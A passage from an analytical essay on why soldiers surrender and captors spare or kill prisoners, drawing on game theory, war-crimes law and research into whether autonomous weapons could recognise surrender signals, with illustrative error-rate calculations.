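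Dollery and Parsons object that captor and captive are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because in that game both players face the same choice. On the battlefield, one side chooses between killing and capturing, while the other chooses between fighting on and giving up. The roles may later reverse, but that is a second game, and what happened in the first can change its payoffs. Dollery and Parsons also think Ferguson treats two different problems as one. When generals want prisoners but privates would rather not escort them, the army has an agency problem, not a dilemma in the game theorist's sense. Firms have the same problem when workers slack off unobserved, and both firms and armies deal with it by supervising people and rewarding or punishing them.

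They do accept his main intuition that soldiers who each look after themselves will kill too many prisoners, which will harm both armies and may prolong the war. They liken this to overfishing, where each boat gains from a bigger catch but the fleet runs out of fish. Overfishing seems a better comparison than the prisoner's dilemma, because the killing also harms the killer's own comrades.

Dollery and Parsons also dispute the history. Huge numbers of soldiers surrendered well before the end of the Second World War, including the French in 1940, the British at Singapore and the Germans in Tunisia. In the Pacific, American efforts to encourage surrender had little success until the emperor's broadcast. Dollery and Parsons conclude that Ferguson's thesis fully applies only to the Eastern Front. That may go slightly too far, since thousands surrendered on Okinawa, though they were a small minority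 of the defenders.

One proposed explanation is that soldiers are more likely to spare prisoners when the same units face each other repeatedly. In the trenches of 1914–18, the same battalions often faced each other for long periods and could punish each other for breaking an informal truce. The Americans in the Pacific met a new garrison on each island, so no such understanding could develop. This is plausible for the Pacific, but it doesn't explain the Eastern Front, where the two armies were in contact for nearly four years, or why prisoner killing was so common in the trenches.

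### A worked example

Suppose a soldier is in a trench that is about to fall, and thinks he has a 30 per cent chance of living if he keeps fighting. To survive a surrender, he must avoid being shot by his own side as he leaves, have his surrender accepted by the captor, and live through captivity. If he puts the chances of these at 90, 80 and 95 per cent, his overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68 per cent, so he surrenders. If he has heard that this enemy kills prisoners, he may lower the second figure to 20 per cent. His overall chance then drops to about 17 per cent, and he fights on.

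Suppose the captor has to take 50 positions like this one. It suffers three casualties at each if the defenders fight and none if they yield. Soldiers differ in what they have heard and how frightened they are, so a few will yield even to a cruel enemy. Say that 60 per cent of positions yield if the captor spared its earlier prisoners, and 10 per cent if it killed them.

A captor with a good reputation has to storm 20 positions and suffers 60 casualties, while one with a bad reputation has to storm 45 and suffers 135. Sparing prisoners therefore saves 50 × 0.5 × 3 = 75 casualties, less any suffered in taking and holding them. Since 30 positions surrender, sparing stops being worthwhile only if the captor suffers more than 2.5 casualties per surrendered position in bringing the prisoners in. That is close to the 3 casualties suffered in storming a position, so an army that cared only about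 its own losses would normally take prisoners.

The squad at the seventh position would benefit from killing its prisoners, even though the army as a whole would be worse off. The squad has already benefited from their surrender, and escorting them might lead to, say, half a casualty on average in the squad. But if it kills them and the news makes each of the remaining 43 positions just one percentage point less likely to surrender, the army will suffer about 1.3 extra casualties, almost all of them in other squads.

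All these figures are invented, and the fall from 60 to 10 per cent matters most. If defenders never hear how earlier prisoners were treated, or would fight to the death regardless, the two percentages are the same and the saving disappears. On Okinawa, years of Japanese indoctrination had closed much of the gap between them.

### Threats from the soldier's own side

Governments know that their soldiers make such calculations, and many have tried to deter surrender by making it more dangerous. In August 1941 Stalin's Order No. 270 declared that Soviet soldiers who surrendered were traitors. They could be shot if they came home, and their wives could go to prison. Japanese recruits learned that their families and country would treat a man who surrendered as if he had never existed. In the example above, a soldier who thinks he has only a 40 per cent chance of getting away from his own side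 has about a 30 per cent chance of surviving a surrender, no better than if he stays put.

A state can also discourage its soldiers from surrendering by making the enemy more likely to kill those who try. German military law forbade soldiers to surrender until they had used up their ammunition. Morrow notes that this often enraged the Americans, who had to advance under fire towards men who raised their hands only at the last moment. A government might even prefer the enemy to mistreat its captured soldiers, since its troops will then fight harder. Morrow suggests that some states mistreat prisoners partly to provoke retaliation, so that their own troops can no longer surrender safely.

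These threats have limits, because once enough men are leaving, there may be nobody left to shoot them. Dollery and Parsons point out that German soldiers surrendered to the western Allies in large numbers despite savage punishments and constant propaganda.

### How surrender spreads

A soldier's decision whether to surrender also depends on what he expects the men beside him to do. He may survive and win if they keep fighting, but he will probably die for nothing if they leave and he fights on. Lehmann and Zhukov (2017), in *Until the Bitter End?*, argue that soldiers judge this partly from earlier battles, so one mass surrender makes the next more likely.

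To test this, they assembled data on 597 battles in 82 wars between states from 1939 to 2011, about 83 per cent of all such wars in that period. They counted each pair of opponents in a battle twice, once from each side, which gave them 1,720 cases. They then tested whether the number of soldiers who surrendered rose with the number who had surrendered earlier in the same war, both in the soldiers' own army and in other armies fighting the same enemy. They allowed for the size of the battle and for lasting differences between countries and between wars. In further models they also allowed for who was attacking and the balance of forces.

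Surrender spread within armies and between armies facing the same enemy. When earlier surrenders in the same army were one standard deviation higher, surrenders in the current battle were 0.27 standard deviations higher (on a logarithmic scale). For surrenders in other armies facing the same enemy, the figure was 0.24. In a simulation of an average Soviet summer battle in the Second World War, raising the number of recent Soviet prisoners from zero to 300,000 increased the expected number of new prisoners from about 69,000 to 297,000. The later article, *Until the Bitter End?* (2018), has the same central finding.

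A collapsing army would produce more and more prisoners even if no soldiers were copying others. This could partly explain the pattern, because the main model fits best when it gives old battles almost as much weight as new ones, which makes its measure close to a running total. However, Lehmann and Zhukov still found an effect, though a smaller one, when they gave recent battles much more weight. They found no clear effect when they replaced past surrenders with past deaths and wounds, or with the ratio of enemy losses to friendly ones. Soldiers apparently paid more attention to whether others had given up than to how badly the war was going.

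Soldiers surrendered in larger numbers after their own generals or admirals had surrendered, perhaps because they no longer believed that officers who were giving up themselves would punish them for it. National characteristics such as democracy, conscription and overall military power explained almost none of the differences in surrender between battles.

The most relevant result for captors is that surrender spread from battle to battle only when the enemy had ratified the Geneva Conventions. Ratification by itself had no clear effect on surrender, but in the roughly 30 per cent of cases where the enemy had not ratified, earlier surrenders made no detectable difference. Lehmann and Zhukov take this to mean that soldiers follow their comrades into captivity only if they expect to survive it, as the worked example assumes. But their data count prisoners, which leaves out soldiers who were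 shot while trying to surrender. Enemies that had not ratified may have received plenty of offers to surrender and refused them.

### Why prisoner treaties hold between some states and fail between others

Morrow starts from the fact that no higher authority can make two states at war keep a treaty. A treaty holds only if each state finds it worthwhile to comply as long as the other does, and each believes that the other sees things the same way.

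Morrow models the battlefield as a long series of encounters, each between two soldiers who will never meet again. Each soldier decides whether to break the rules. If neither does, both score 0, and if both do, both score −1. If only one does, he may gain something, which Morrow calls temptation, and the other suffers a loss, which Morrow calls vulnerability. If that loss is −3, a soldier who expects his enemy to break the rules does better to break them too, since −1 beats −3, even if he would never have done so unprovoked. If the loss is only −0.5, he does better to keep to the rules and accept it.

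Taking prisoners involves high vulnerability, because a soldier who trusts a false surrender can die. When vulnerability is high, the same two armies can end up mostly sparing prisoners or mostly killing them, depending on what they expect of each other. If both expect decency, only the few soldiers who are tempted anyway will kill prisoners. If both expect the worst, nearly all soldiers will kill them in self-defence, and each killing confirms the expectation. This helps explain why surrendering to the German army was fairly safe in France but deadly in Ukraine, though the German government had also ordered much of the killing in Ukraine.

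A treaty can help because each side can learn from it what to expect before a war starts. States that don't intend to spare prisoners often decline to ratify, and other states can take that as a warning. Neither the Soviet Union nor Japan had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, and North Korea and China were outside the treaties during the Korean War. Iraq and Iran are the main exception to this pattern.

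Even willing states have trouble keeping the bargain, since they can't see what happens behind enemy lines. Camp inspections help, but inspectors can't monitor a battlefield, where witnesses rarely report their friends. A government that hears of a prisoner killed there has to guess whether it was one soldier's crime or a policy. If it retaliates for every rumour, it can start a feud neither side wanted. After the Dieppe raid in 1942, the Germans found that Canadians had tied the hands of some German prisoners. The Germans tied the hands of Commonwealth prisoners in response, and the British then did the same to German prisoners.

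Morrow tested these ideas on wars between states in the twentieth century, grading how well each side obeyed the rules on eight subjects. Retaliation was common but seldom exact. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, retaliation was between 28 and 162 per cent stronger and full compliance was somewhat more common. Compliance was best for chemical and biological weapons and worst for civilians, with prisoners of war second to last. Morrow attributes the ranking largely to who can break each rule. Any private can shoot a prisoner, but he can't use poison gas unless his commanders issue it.

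He found little sign that conscience alone restrains states. Democracies behaved better than other states when they had ratified a treaty and worst of all when they had not, partly because of aerial bombing, which no treaty specifically covered. One side rarely kept the rules while the other constantly broke them. In many of the cases where this did happen, the better-behaved side could not hit back, like North Korea under American bombing.

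### Who abuses prisoners

Geoffrey Wallace, another political scientist, studied the treatment of prisoners in more than a century of wars. He told Rutgers Today that democracies are half as likely as autocracies to commit the worst kinds of abuse. He attributes this less to kindness than to the fact that elected leaders answer to their soldiers' families, and so have more to fear if the enemy retaliates. His article *Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?* gives democratic norms a larger role. Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* gives qualified support to the idea that democracies follow the laws of war when they expect the enemy to do the same.

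Captors also treat prisoners worse in long wars of attrition, when they are desperate for labour or hope to break the enemy's will by hurting captives. They treat prisoners worst when they want to keep the land they are conquering, because former soldiers are the people most likely to organise resistance. Even a prisoner who surrendered sincerely is dangerous to such a captor. Germany's war in the east was both a war of attrition and a war of conquest.

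In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, two autocracies with very different cultures fought a bloody conflict over territory but treated each other's prisoners fairly humanely. The case is Wallace's favourite counterexample to pessimism, and it also counts against a simple reading of his own results. He adds that the restraints on democracies are weaker in wars against insurgents, as American abuse of detainees after 2001 showed. Insurgents hold few prisoners, so a democracy has less reason to fear retaliation.

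### When the captor has nobody to lose

If machines replace the infantry in the example of the 50 positions, sparing prisoners saves no casualties (50 × 0.5 × 0), though it still saves equipment and time. If the attacker loses three robots at each defended position instead of three soldiers, a good reputation saves 75 robots. But a commander can weigh that saving by the price of a robot, so the reason to spare anyone weakens as the machines get cheaper.

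Custody may still require people, as it did for some of the Russians who surrendered to Ukrainian robots. If a force sends humans forward only to collect prisoners, accepting a surrender becomes the only part of the battle in which it can lose people, so sparing prisoners would risk its soldiers' lives rather than save them. The defenders also lose bargaining power. A garrison behind an intact wall could get good terms because an assault would kill many of the attackers, but soldiers who can only destroy drones have much less to offer in return for their lives.

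Reciprocity would disappear too if the force had no people in it, since the enemy could never capture any. Eric Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, summarises one of the conditions under which states break the law, which is when they gain by ignoring it even if the enemy ignores it as well. A state with no soldiers to lose would meet that condition for the law on prisoners. The enemy might retaliate in another way, such as against civilians, but Morrow found little evidence that states regularly answer violations of one kind with violations of another. Morrow also thinks states signed prisoner treaties partly to reassure conscripts, because citizens are more willing to serve if their government has done what it can to protect them in captivity. A state without soldiers would not have that reason.

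No army today fights without soldiers who could be captured. Ukraine and Russia both use robots, but each also has soldiers held prisoner by the other. A Ukrainian crew that kills surrendering Russians by remote control endangers Ukrainian prisoners, just as an infantryman who did the same would. Reciprocity weakens as fewer people go to the front and vanishes only when nobody does. A rich state that fought a poor one from a safe distance, using only machines, would come closest to fighting without it.

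Two of the other reasons don't depend on the captor's casualties. Prisoners still have information, although a captor needs only a few prisoners to get it. The law also still applies in full, since it requires quarter whether or not the captor is in danger. Some of the law's force comes from how soldiers see themselves. Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* describes troops who treat prisoners well because they want the enemy, or the world, to regard them as civilised. A state could want that even if it had no soldiers for the enemy to mistreat. Morrow's figures suggest that this motive is fairly weak by itself.

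On the other hand, a machine lacks some of the motives that lead soldiers to kill prisoners. Many of the soldiers who did so on the Western Front wanted revenge or feared a trick. A machine doesn't want revenge, and if a man it approaches turns out to have a grenade, its owner loses only hardware, so it can wait until his intentions are clear. In Morrow's terms, its vulnerability is close to zero, so it isn't under the pressure to kill in self-defence that can turn a few crimes into a general slaughter. Armies have also deliberately stirred up anger in their soldiers, which they don't need to do with machines. Schneider's *Making Killers* describes how the US Army trained recruits in the Second World War to hate the Germans because its officers thought Americans were otherwise unsuited to killing.

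The argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, because the pilot of a remotely operated drone is out of danger but can still be furious. A machine feels no fear or anger, but it also lacks the pity that the pilot over Bakhmut reportedly felt. A lack of emotion also doesn't help when the motive for killing prisoners is practical. The massacre at Hooge was reportedly about rations, and a planner with no feelings could decide that prisoners need too many guards and too much food.

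Autonomous weapons would also change who is responsible for refusing quarter. Individual soldiers often make that decision now, which is why prisoners rank so low in Morrow's table. With autonomous weapons, it would depend on the people who design and deploy them, as the use of poison gas depends on commanders. That should make refusals easier to trace, and perhaps rarer, if Morrow is right about why states have mostly complied with the ban on gas. But he also found that violations were far more serious on average when they were government policy. States still had a fairly good record in about two-thirds of the cases where soldiers broke the rules on their own, but a poor one in nearly three out of five cases where the state chose to break them. An officer who wanted no prisoners in 1916 had to rely on his men to carry out the order, and some of them took prisoners anyway.

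## What makes a surrender recognisable to a machine

A machine can spare a surrendering soldier only if it can tell him apart from one who is still fighting. People often fail at this. The Canadians at Hill 70 who shot a German walking towards them with a rifle in his hand could see him, but they couldn't tell what he meant to do. The law expects the person surrendering to make his intention clear, and the captor to notice if a reasonable captor would have. It doesn't expect captors to judge every case correctly. This rule developed between people who could see and hear each other, and it is harder to apply when a soldier is surrendering to a drone with a camera.

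### The legal tests

The legal scholar Russell Buchan's test for a valid surrender has three stages, and Jasutis and colleagues want armies to train every soldier to apply it:

1. Has the person done something that clearly shows he no longer intends to take part in the fighting?
2. Is it reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the other side to notice the offer and respond to it?
3. Has the person submitted unconditionally to the captor's authority?

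The first stage requires a clear act, whatever the person intends. The European Court of Human Rights applied this in *Korbely v. Hungary* (2008), about a shooting during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. An insurgent leader, Tamás Kaszás, faced a group of officers with a pistol hidden in his coat. When a policeman the insurgents had disarmed said that Kaszás had a gun, one of his companions asked him to give it up. Kaszás quarrelled, then drew the pistol, and the officers' men shot him. He may have been about to hand it over, and the court called his intentions unknown. It still held that he had not surrendered, because a person who wants to surrender has to lay down his arms and raise his hands, or at least raise his hands.

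The second stage excuses a captor who could not reasonably have noticed the surrender. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks fitted with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. The official American report argued that an offer of surrender has to come when the other side can receive it and act on it, which is difficult during hard fighting.

The third stage lasts as long as the captivity does. A captor can tell people who have surrendered to kneel, lie down, keep quiet or put their hands behind their backs, and those who refuse have not submitted. But the captor can't order them into danger and then treat a refusal as a hostile act. A machine would therefore need a way to give orders and check whether people follow them.

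The US Defense Department's law of war manual similarly requires a surrender to be genuine, clear and unconditional, and the other side must be able to accept it. Whether a machine that can't take prisoners can accept a surrender is a separate dispute. Requiring a surrender to be genuine goes further than Buchan's first stage, because a clear signal can still be a lie.

### Clear to whom?

Both tests make the person surrendering responsible for being clear. According to *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), by the American military law teachers William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, an army has no duty to presume that the enemy has surrendered if it has received no clear expression of a genuine intention to do so.

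A surrender signal that is clear to one observer may go undetected by another. A soldier surrendering to infantry knows roughly what they can see and hear because their senses are like his, but a soldier under a drone doesn't know whether it has a thermal camera or a microphone, or whether anyone is watching the feed. Shouting "I surrender" is a valid signal in law, but a machine without a microphone will not detect it.

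Ukraine makes surrender to a drone easier to recognise by telling Russian soldiers in advance what to do. A man who has arranged his surrender goes to an agreed place, keeps the drone in sight and raises both hands, and the operator moves the drone up and down to show that he has understood. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte think an operator can easily recognise a surrender under these conditions. A machine might well manage it too, but a soldier whom an autonomous weapon surprises in a wood has no such procedure to follow.

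The attacker also has a duty, because Article 41 of the 1977 protocol protects people whom the attacker *should* have recognised as out of the fight. The philosopher Nathan Wood explains in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026) that this depends on what the attacker could reasonably have known at the time, a standard lawyers call the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom the Americans tried at Nuremberg. An infantryman clearing a trench can look at a wounded man and hear him scream before deciding whether to fire. The pilot of a fast jet can do neither, so his duty is lighter. For an autonomous weapon, Wood writes, the standard will depend on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

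On its own, this would favour armies with poor cameras. Buchan's second stage offers one answer, which is that it may be reasonable to expect a commander to check for a surrender with equipment he has to hand, such as night-vision goggles or good binoculars, provided that checking does not compromise the military objective. By the same reasoning, a commander who launched a drone with a poor camera when one with a good camera was available can't easily use the poor camera as an excuse.

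Wood gives another answer, which is that a weapon's limitations restrict where its user may send it but do not excuse the user. He adds in a note that a weapon certain to kill every enemy would break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An autonomous weapon therefore needs at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, or a task in which the problem can't arise, such as a single strike. On this reading, the important legal decision is whether to launch the weapon, because a machine that can't detect raised hands when it is launched won't detect them later. Wood's answer leaves open how poor a weapon's sensor has to be before launching the weapon becomes unreasonable.

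### Sparrow's argument

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the first detailed argument that machines would struggle to recognise surrender. He wrote about the ethics and left the law to others. He accepted that a sophisticated enough machine could recognise surrender in principle, since people can. He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that machines would learn to distinguish military targets from civilian ones in at least some settings. Even then, he expected recognising surrender to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

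Sparrow's first reason was that recognising a surrender requires a machine to perceive what someone is doing, whereas finding a target only requires it to recognise what something is. He suggests that a weapon might identify enemy soldiers by looking for any heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That might find soldiers quite well, but it would still count a man as a target after he had dropped his rifle at his feet and put his hands up.

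His second reason was context. The signals for surrender differ between countries and between types of unit, and the two sides in a war may not share the same conventions. Sparrow concludes that a captor who recognises a surrender is really recognising an intention, or rather three of them. The person surrendering intends:

- to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control;
- to signal this, so that the enemy perceives it;
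- to make the signal such that it would be negligent or unreasonable for the enemy to miss it.

A soldier who throws away his rifle and slips off home has only the first intention, while one who lifts a hand slightly, hoping the enemy will notice and his own officer will not, has the first two.

Sparrow includes the third because surrender is what philosophers of language, following J. L. Austin, call a performative, an act that a person carries out by declaring it, as a chess player resigns by saying "I resign". A soldier who signals surrender and sincerely means to stop fighting has surrendered, and he immediately changes from a lawful target to a protected person. His status changes because he means the signal as a declaration and others can take it as one, so a machine has to recognise more than the movement of raised arms. People are very good at reading one another's intentions, which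 Sparrow attributes to a long evolutionary history, and he thought it would be extremely hard to build a machine that came close. The machine would also have to tell sincere signals from feigned ones, which is even harder.

A training exercise set by Jasutis and colleagues shows how much context can matter. Forty enemy soldiers lay down their weapons 200 metres away and walk towards your trench. At 50 metres, twenty of them start to run. They may be attacking, or they may be running from their own side's fire, as Anitin was at Bakhmut. It also matters whether anyone told them to walk slowly. The suggested answer is that the captors can shoot the runners if the context points to a trick, but must judge the other twenty separately. A posture detector would correctly report twenty unarmed people running and twenty walking, but that isn't enough to decide what to do.

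### Ships, submarines, aircraft, tanks and infantry

Machines can identify some military targets fairly easily. Sparrow mentions submarines, warships, fighter aircraft and radar installations, and notes that every ship has its own acoustic profile. But even when a target is easy to identify, its crew may have no good way to signal surrender to a machine.

A warship traditionally surrenders by lowering its flag, a simple, discrete signal that only an attacker close enough to see it will notice. Wood concedes that ships and aircraft now often fight from beyond visual range, and says their crews can surrender over an open radio channel instead. A radio message should suit a machine better than any gesture because the machine doesn't need to interpret an image, though it does need to work out which vessel sent the message. A submerged submarine would have to surface or transmit to signal surrender.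 The captain's decision to surrender doesn't by itself change the engine noise that a homing torpedo follows.

Wood says that a pilot can signal surrender by waggling the wings, but Jasutis and colleagues say that no signal is universally accepted for aircraft. They suggest announcing the surrender by radio, jettisoning weapons and lowering the landing gear. A pilot who stays in the cockpit still has the means to fight, so his signal is less convincing than an infantryman's. If he bails out, the law protects him as he comes down.

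A tank commander might surrender by turning the main gun away and having his crew climb out. A machine could probably measure the turret's angle easily, but once the crew are outside, it has to recognise the surrender of people on foot, which is the hardest case.

Infantry are small, often half hidden, and can surrender using many different signals. The Red Cross commentary on Article 41 allows a soldier who is taken by surprise to surrender by raising his arms while still carrying his weapon, so a detector that required no visible weapon would miss some lawful surrenders. The ICRC includes the white flag in its definition of surrender, and the Dominican Republic's military manual also accepts it, but several other states hold that it signals only a request for talks. Anyone labelling pictures to train a detector would have to decide which interpretation is right. Some men in a trench may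 also raise their hands while others keep firing. The law still protects those who have surrendered, so a machine would have to track each man separately.

### Does a machine have to read minds?

Wood thinks Sparrow and other critics have asked too much of machines. The treaty protects someone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and the other side has no duty to work out what he secretly wants. Wood also points out that the recognised gestures, such as laying down a rifle and raising both hands, communicate surrender and also leave a person less able to harm anyone. He says machines can reliably recognise these visible patterns.

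Wood seems right about the ordinary case, and Sparrow's third intention supports him. If a person who surrenders is trying to make his signal impossible to miss, he will choose the most obvious and conventional gesture he knows, and hold it. That is much easier to recognise than most human intentions. Wood's argument works less well when a frightened man gives his signal badly, or when later events cast doubt on a clear signal, as with the twenty runners. It also doesn't cover the badly wounded, whom the law protects without any signal. Wood accepts that their condition can be hard to judge, because an injured soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target.

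There is less evidence that machines can already do this reliably. Wood states that some existing autonomous platforms recognise the gestures of surrender, but his note on the point reports only a claim that certain South Korean defence systems can demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it. The note cites two publications from 2015, one of them a BBC feature, and Wood gives no error rates. Recognising surrender is also easier for a sentry gun than for a drone, because the gun monitors the same stretch of ground every day and can order an intruder to put his hands up, then look for that gesture.

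### What tests of machine vision have measured

Sparrow's 2015 assessment of computer vision is out of date. He wrote that even the best systems could not reliably recognise objects in real time while moving through varied surroundings, but software now finds people in drone video and traces the position of their joints frame by frame. Wood notes that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. General-purpose AI models can also describe what the people in a video are doing, which provides some of the context Sparrow thought was missing. However, a cheap attack drone may lack the computing power to run such a model, and jamming can cut it off from a server that could.

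*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists basic signs of surrender among recognition problems that range from easy to difficult "but not impossible". It demonstrated one of the easy ones, finding red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposed training a model on the many combat videos available online, with equal shares of day and night footage, but the data still had to be collected. The machine would learn to recognise combatants and leave everyone else alone, including anyone it couldn't classify.

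Most of the directly relevant experiments concern people who want to give a drone instructions or call it for help. In 2021, Chang Liu and Tamás Szirányi reported more than 99 per cent accuracy for a system that recognised ten rescue gestures from the air. It reduced each person to a skeleton of 18 joints and passed the skeleton to a small neural network. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation*, explains why that figure is weak evidence of how well the system would work on strangers. All the data came from six people, and the researchers picked 10 per cent of the samples at random for testing. They therefore tested the network on the same people it had trained on, and it could have learned their builds and habits as well as the gestures.

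Varga shows only that this test can't measure how well the system would do with new people. The mistake is common. A review that Varga cites found leaks between training and test data, of this or other kinds, in at least 294 papers across 17 fields. The mistake matters particularly for surrender, because a soldier who surrenders to a weapon will almost always be someone who wasn't in its training data.

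Distance and poor video quality also make gestures harder to recognise. *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (2025), which compares four methods of detecting hand gestures, names the drone's rapid movement and its changing distance from the person as obstacles. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) criticises earlier gesture systems for reporting their accuracy on curated images rather than on video received from the aircraft. It found that face recognition fell short of its benchmark results after the picture had passed through a drone's camera, video compression and radio link. Two raised arms are much bigger than facial details, so they may remain easier to recognise. The study's data came from a single operator, so it describes its figures as an upper limit on how well the system would work for anyone else.

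None of these experiments tested a detector on soldiers surrendering. The participants wanted the drone to understand them and had learned the right gestures, while a soldier under attack may be limping, lying in a ditch or able to lift only one arm. The evidence gives good reason to think a machine can recognise a standard gesture made by a cooperative person in plain view, but it doesn't provide an error rate for a battlefield.

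### How reliable is reliable enough?

Even with a good error rate, someone would have to say whether it was good enough. Sparrow sets out three possible standards.

The lowest standard is the performance of actual soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, its best-known defender, applies it to targeting in general. He argues that once a machine does better than the soldiers it replaces, using it will save lives, so anyone who judges the rules of war by their consequences should accept it.

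A higher standard is the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check for a surrender, as we expect them to. Real soldiers are sometimes careless about this, and some don't bother. Sparrow argues that we owe a surrendered enemy no less effort when we send a robot. This standard is also the closest of the three to Article 41, which protects people whose surrender an attacker should have recognised.

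The highest of the three standards Sparrow considers is near perfection, rather than perfection, because nobody can prove that a system will never fail. A soldier who makes a reasonable mistake may not deserve blame, but he has still killed someone he had a duty not to attack. We have reason to forgive people because human senses and attention are limited. There is no obvious upper limit on how well a machine might do, so it is less clear why we should excuse its mistakes. Sparrow thinks this standard is the most contentious of the three, and he doesn't choose between them.

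The lowest standard is hard to apply because nobody knows how well actual soldiers recognise surrender. Richard Holmes's estimate for the Western Front, a survival rate of at most half, would be easy to beat. But the deaths include men killed by shells on the way back and men whom soldiers recognised as surrendering and shot anyway. A detector that beat that figure might still be worse than a soldier at telling who is surrendering. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to show soldiers and machines the same footage and count the mistakes of each.

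### A thousand encounters

Suppose an autonomous weapon meets 1,000 enemy soldiers, one at a time, and 20 of them are surrendering. Its detector catches 95 per cent of surrenders and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. It therefore finds 19 of the 20 and misses one, whom the weapon attacks. It also wrongly flags about 20 of the other 980. Only about half of its alerts are genuine, despite its low error rates, because the soldiers who are not surrendering far outnumber those who are.

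A detector of this kind typically gives each person a score for how much he seems to be surrendering, and the weapon holds its fire when the score passes a threshold. Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. These invented but plausible figures are for the same detector at three settings:

| Setting | Surrenders found | Surrenders missed | False alarms | Genuine share of alerts |
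|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 16 | 4 | 2 | 89% |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly flags 2%) | 19 | 1 | 20 | 49% |
| Lenient (catches 99%, wrongly flags 8%) | 19.8 | 0.2 | 78 | 20% |

The strict setting would look best to a crew checking the alerts, since nearly all of them are genuine, but it leads to four times as many deaths among surrendering soldiers as the middle one. Moving from strict to middle spares three more people and adds about 18 false alarms, or six for each life. Moving from middle to lenient adds more than 70 for each further life. The people who set the threshold are in effect deciding how many attacks they will hold back to avoid killing one person who has surrendered.

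Wrongly concluding that an enemy is surrendering endangers an infantryman but not a machine's operator, so an army that uses machines can usually set them to recognise surrender more leniently, though an enemy spared by mistake could go on to kill someone else. The army also can't rely on a human reviewing alerts to catch the surrenders that a strict setting misses. As Sparrow points out, a machine that wrongly classifies a man as not surrendering will not send an alert about him, so the human would have to approve every attack.

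The value of an alert also depends on how many people are surrendering. If an army is collapsing and 200 of the 1,000 want to give up, the detector at its middle setting finds 190 of them and raises 16 false alarms, so 92 per cent of its alerts are genuine. If only two want to give up, about 9 per cent of its alerts are genuine, and a crew that sees ten false alarms for every real surrender may start to ignore them. At one of Ukraine's agreed meeting places, almost everyone who turns up with raised hands has come to surrender, which is partly why recognition is easy there.

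Looking twice would help if the weapon had time and attacked only when neither look found a surrender. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of missing a surrender would fall from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, while false alarms would roughly double to about 39. But two looks a second apart are far from independent, because the smoke or wounded arm that caused the first miss will probably cause a second. The mistakes are also unlikely to fall evenly on everyone who surrenders. A detector that catches 95 per cent of surrenders overall might catch nearly all those by healthy men standing in daylight and almost none by men who can't stand up.

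## Surrendering to a machine that cannot take prisoners

Suppose a drone's operator sees a man raise his hands and understands that he wants to surrender. The drone can't search him or tie his wrists, and the nearest friendly soldier may be an hour's walk away. Military lawyers disagree about whether the man has surrendered at that point, or only once somebody is able to take him into custody. On the second view, the operator may lawfully kill him while his hands are still up.

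Helicopter crews faced this problem before drone operators did, and much of the argument began with them.

### Does a captor have to be able to hold prisoners?

Under the US Defense Department's law of war manual, a surrender protects someone only if the other side can feasibly accept it. Jasutis and colleagues explain that this means taking custody must be practical and safe, and they repeat two of the manual's examples. In one, a gun crew shoots at an aircraft and then raises its hands seconds before a second aircraft attacks. The pilots cannot practically land to take the crew prisoner. In the other, a soldier throws down his rifle 50 metres from an enemy trench while the rest of his unit is still charging it.

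The same manual forbids refusing a surrender because prisoners would be inconvenient or impractical to guard. It seems to distinguish between a force that can't take prisoners and one that doesn't want the trouble of keeping them. Though clear in principle, this distinction can be hard for a pilot to apply.

On the strict view, people on the ground can never surrender to an aircraft, because its crew can't take them into custody. During the Iraq War, an American Apache helicopter attacked a truck carrying two Iraqi insurgents, and its crew then radioed headquarters that the men had got out and wanted to surrender. Headquarters replied that, according to a military lawyer, they "cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets", so the crew killed them both. The exchange became public in October 2010, when WikiLeaks published the military's logs. The British scholar Adam Roberts called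 the lawyer's advice "dogmatic and wrong".

The crew had recognised the surrender and had time to ask for legal advice, so neither poor visibility nor haste explains these deaths.

Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte prefer a case-by-case view, which they describe as predominant. A crew would have to consider whether it can keep watching the men, whether troops are close enough to fetch them, and how dangerous it is to wait. They argue that this approach spares people when surrender can work and also benefits the attacker, while letting commanders protect their own forces and guard against abuse.

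Such surrenders have precedents, some involving the same type of helicopter. Articles of War's *The “I Want to Live” Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* (2023), by the American generals and law teachers David Wallace and Shane Reeves, mentions Iraqi soldiers who surrendered to Apache and Kiowa helicopters during the 1991 Gulf War. The drone surrender that Jasutis and colleagues describe happened in the same war, on Faylaka Island near Kuwait City. The US Navy was using propeller-driven Pioneer drones to spot targets for its guns and check the damage. When one flew low over the island after a naval bombardment, several Iraqi soldiers signalled their surrender to it, and coalition troops landed and took them prisoner. The soldiers had good reason to take the small drone seriously, since the Navy could shell the targets it spotted.

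These precedents are a problem for the strict view. But at Faylaka someone could come to collect the prisoners, so the precedents don't settle what a crew must do when that isn't possible.

Jasutis and colleagues give the most protective answer, which is to drop the feasibility condition. Article 41 of the 1977 protocol protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" and doesn't mention feasibility. They also object to the American manual's use of the word "offer", because it suggests that the attacker may decline. In their view, the attacker has to stop attacking but doesn't necessarily have to detain anyone.

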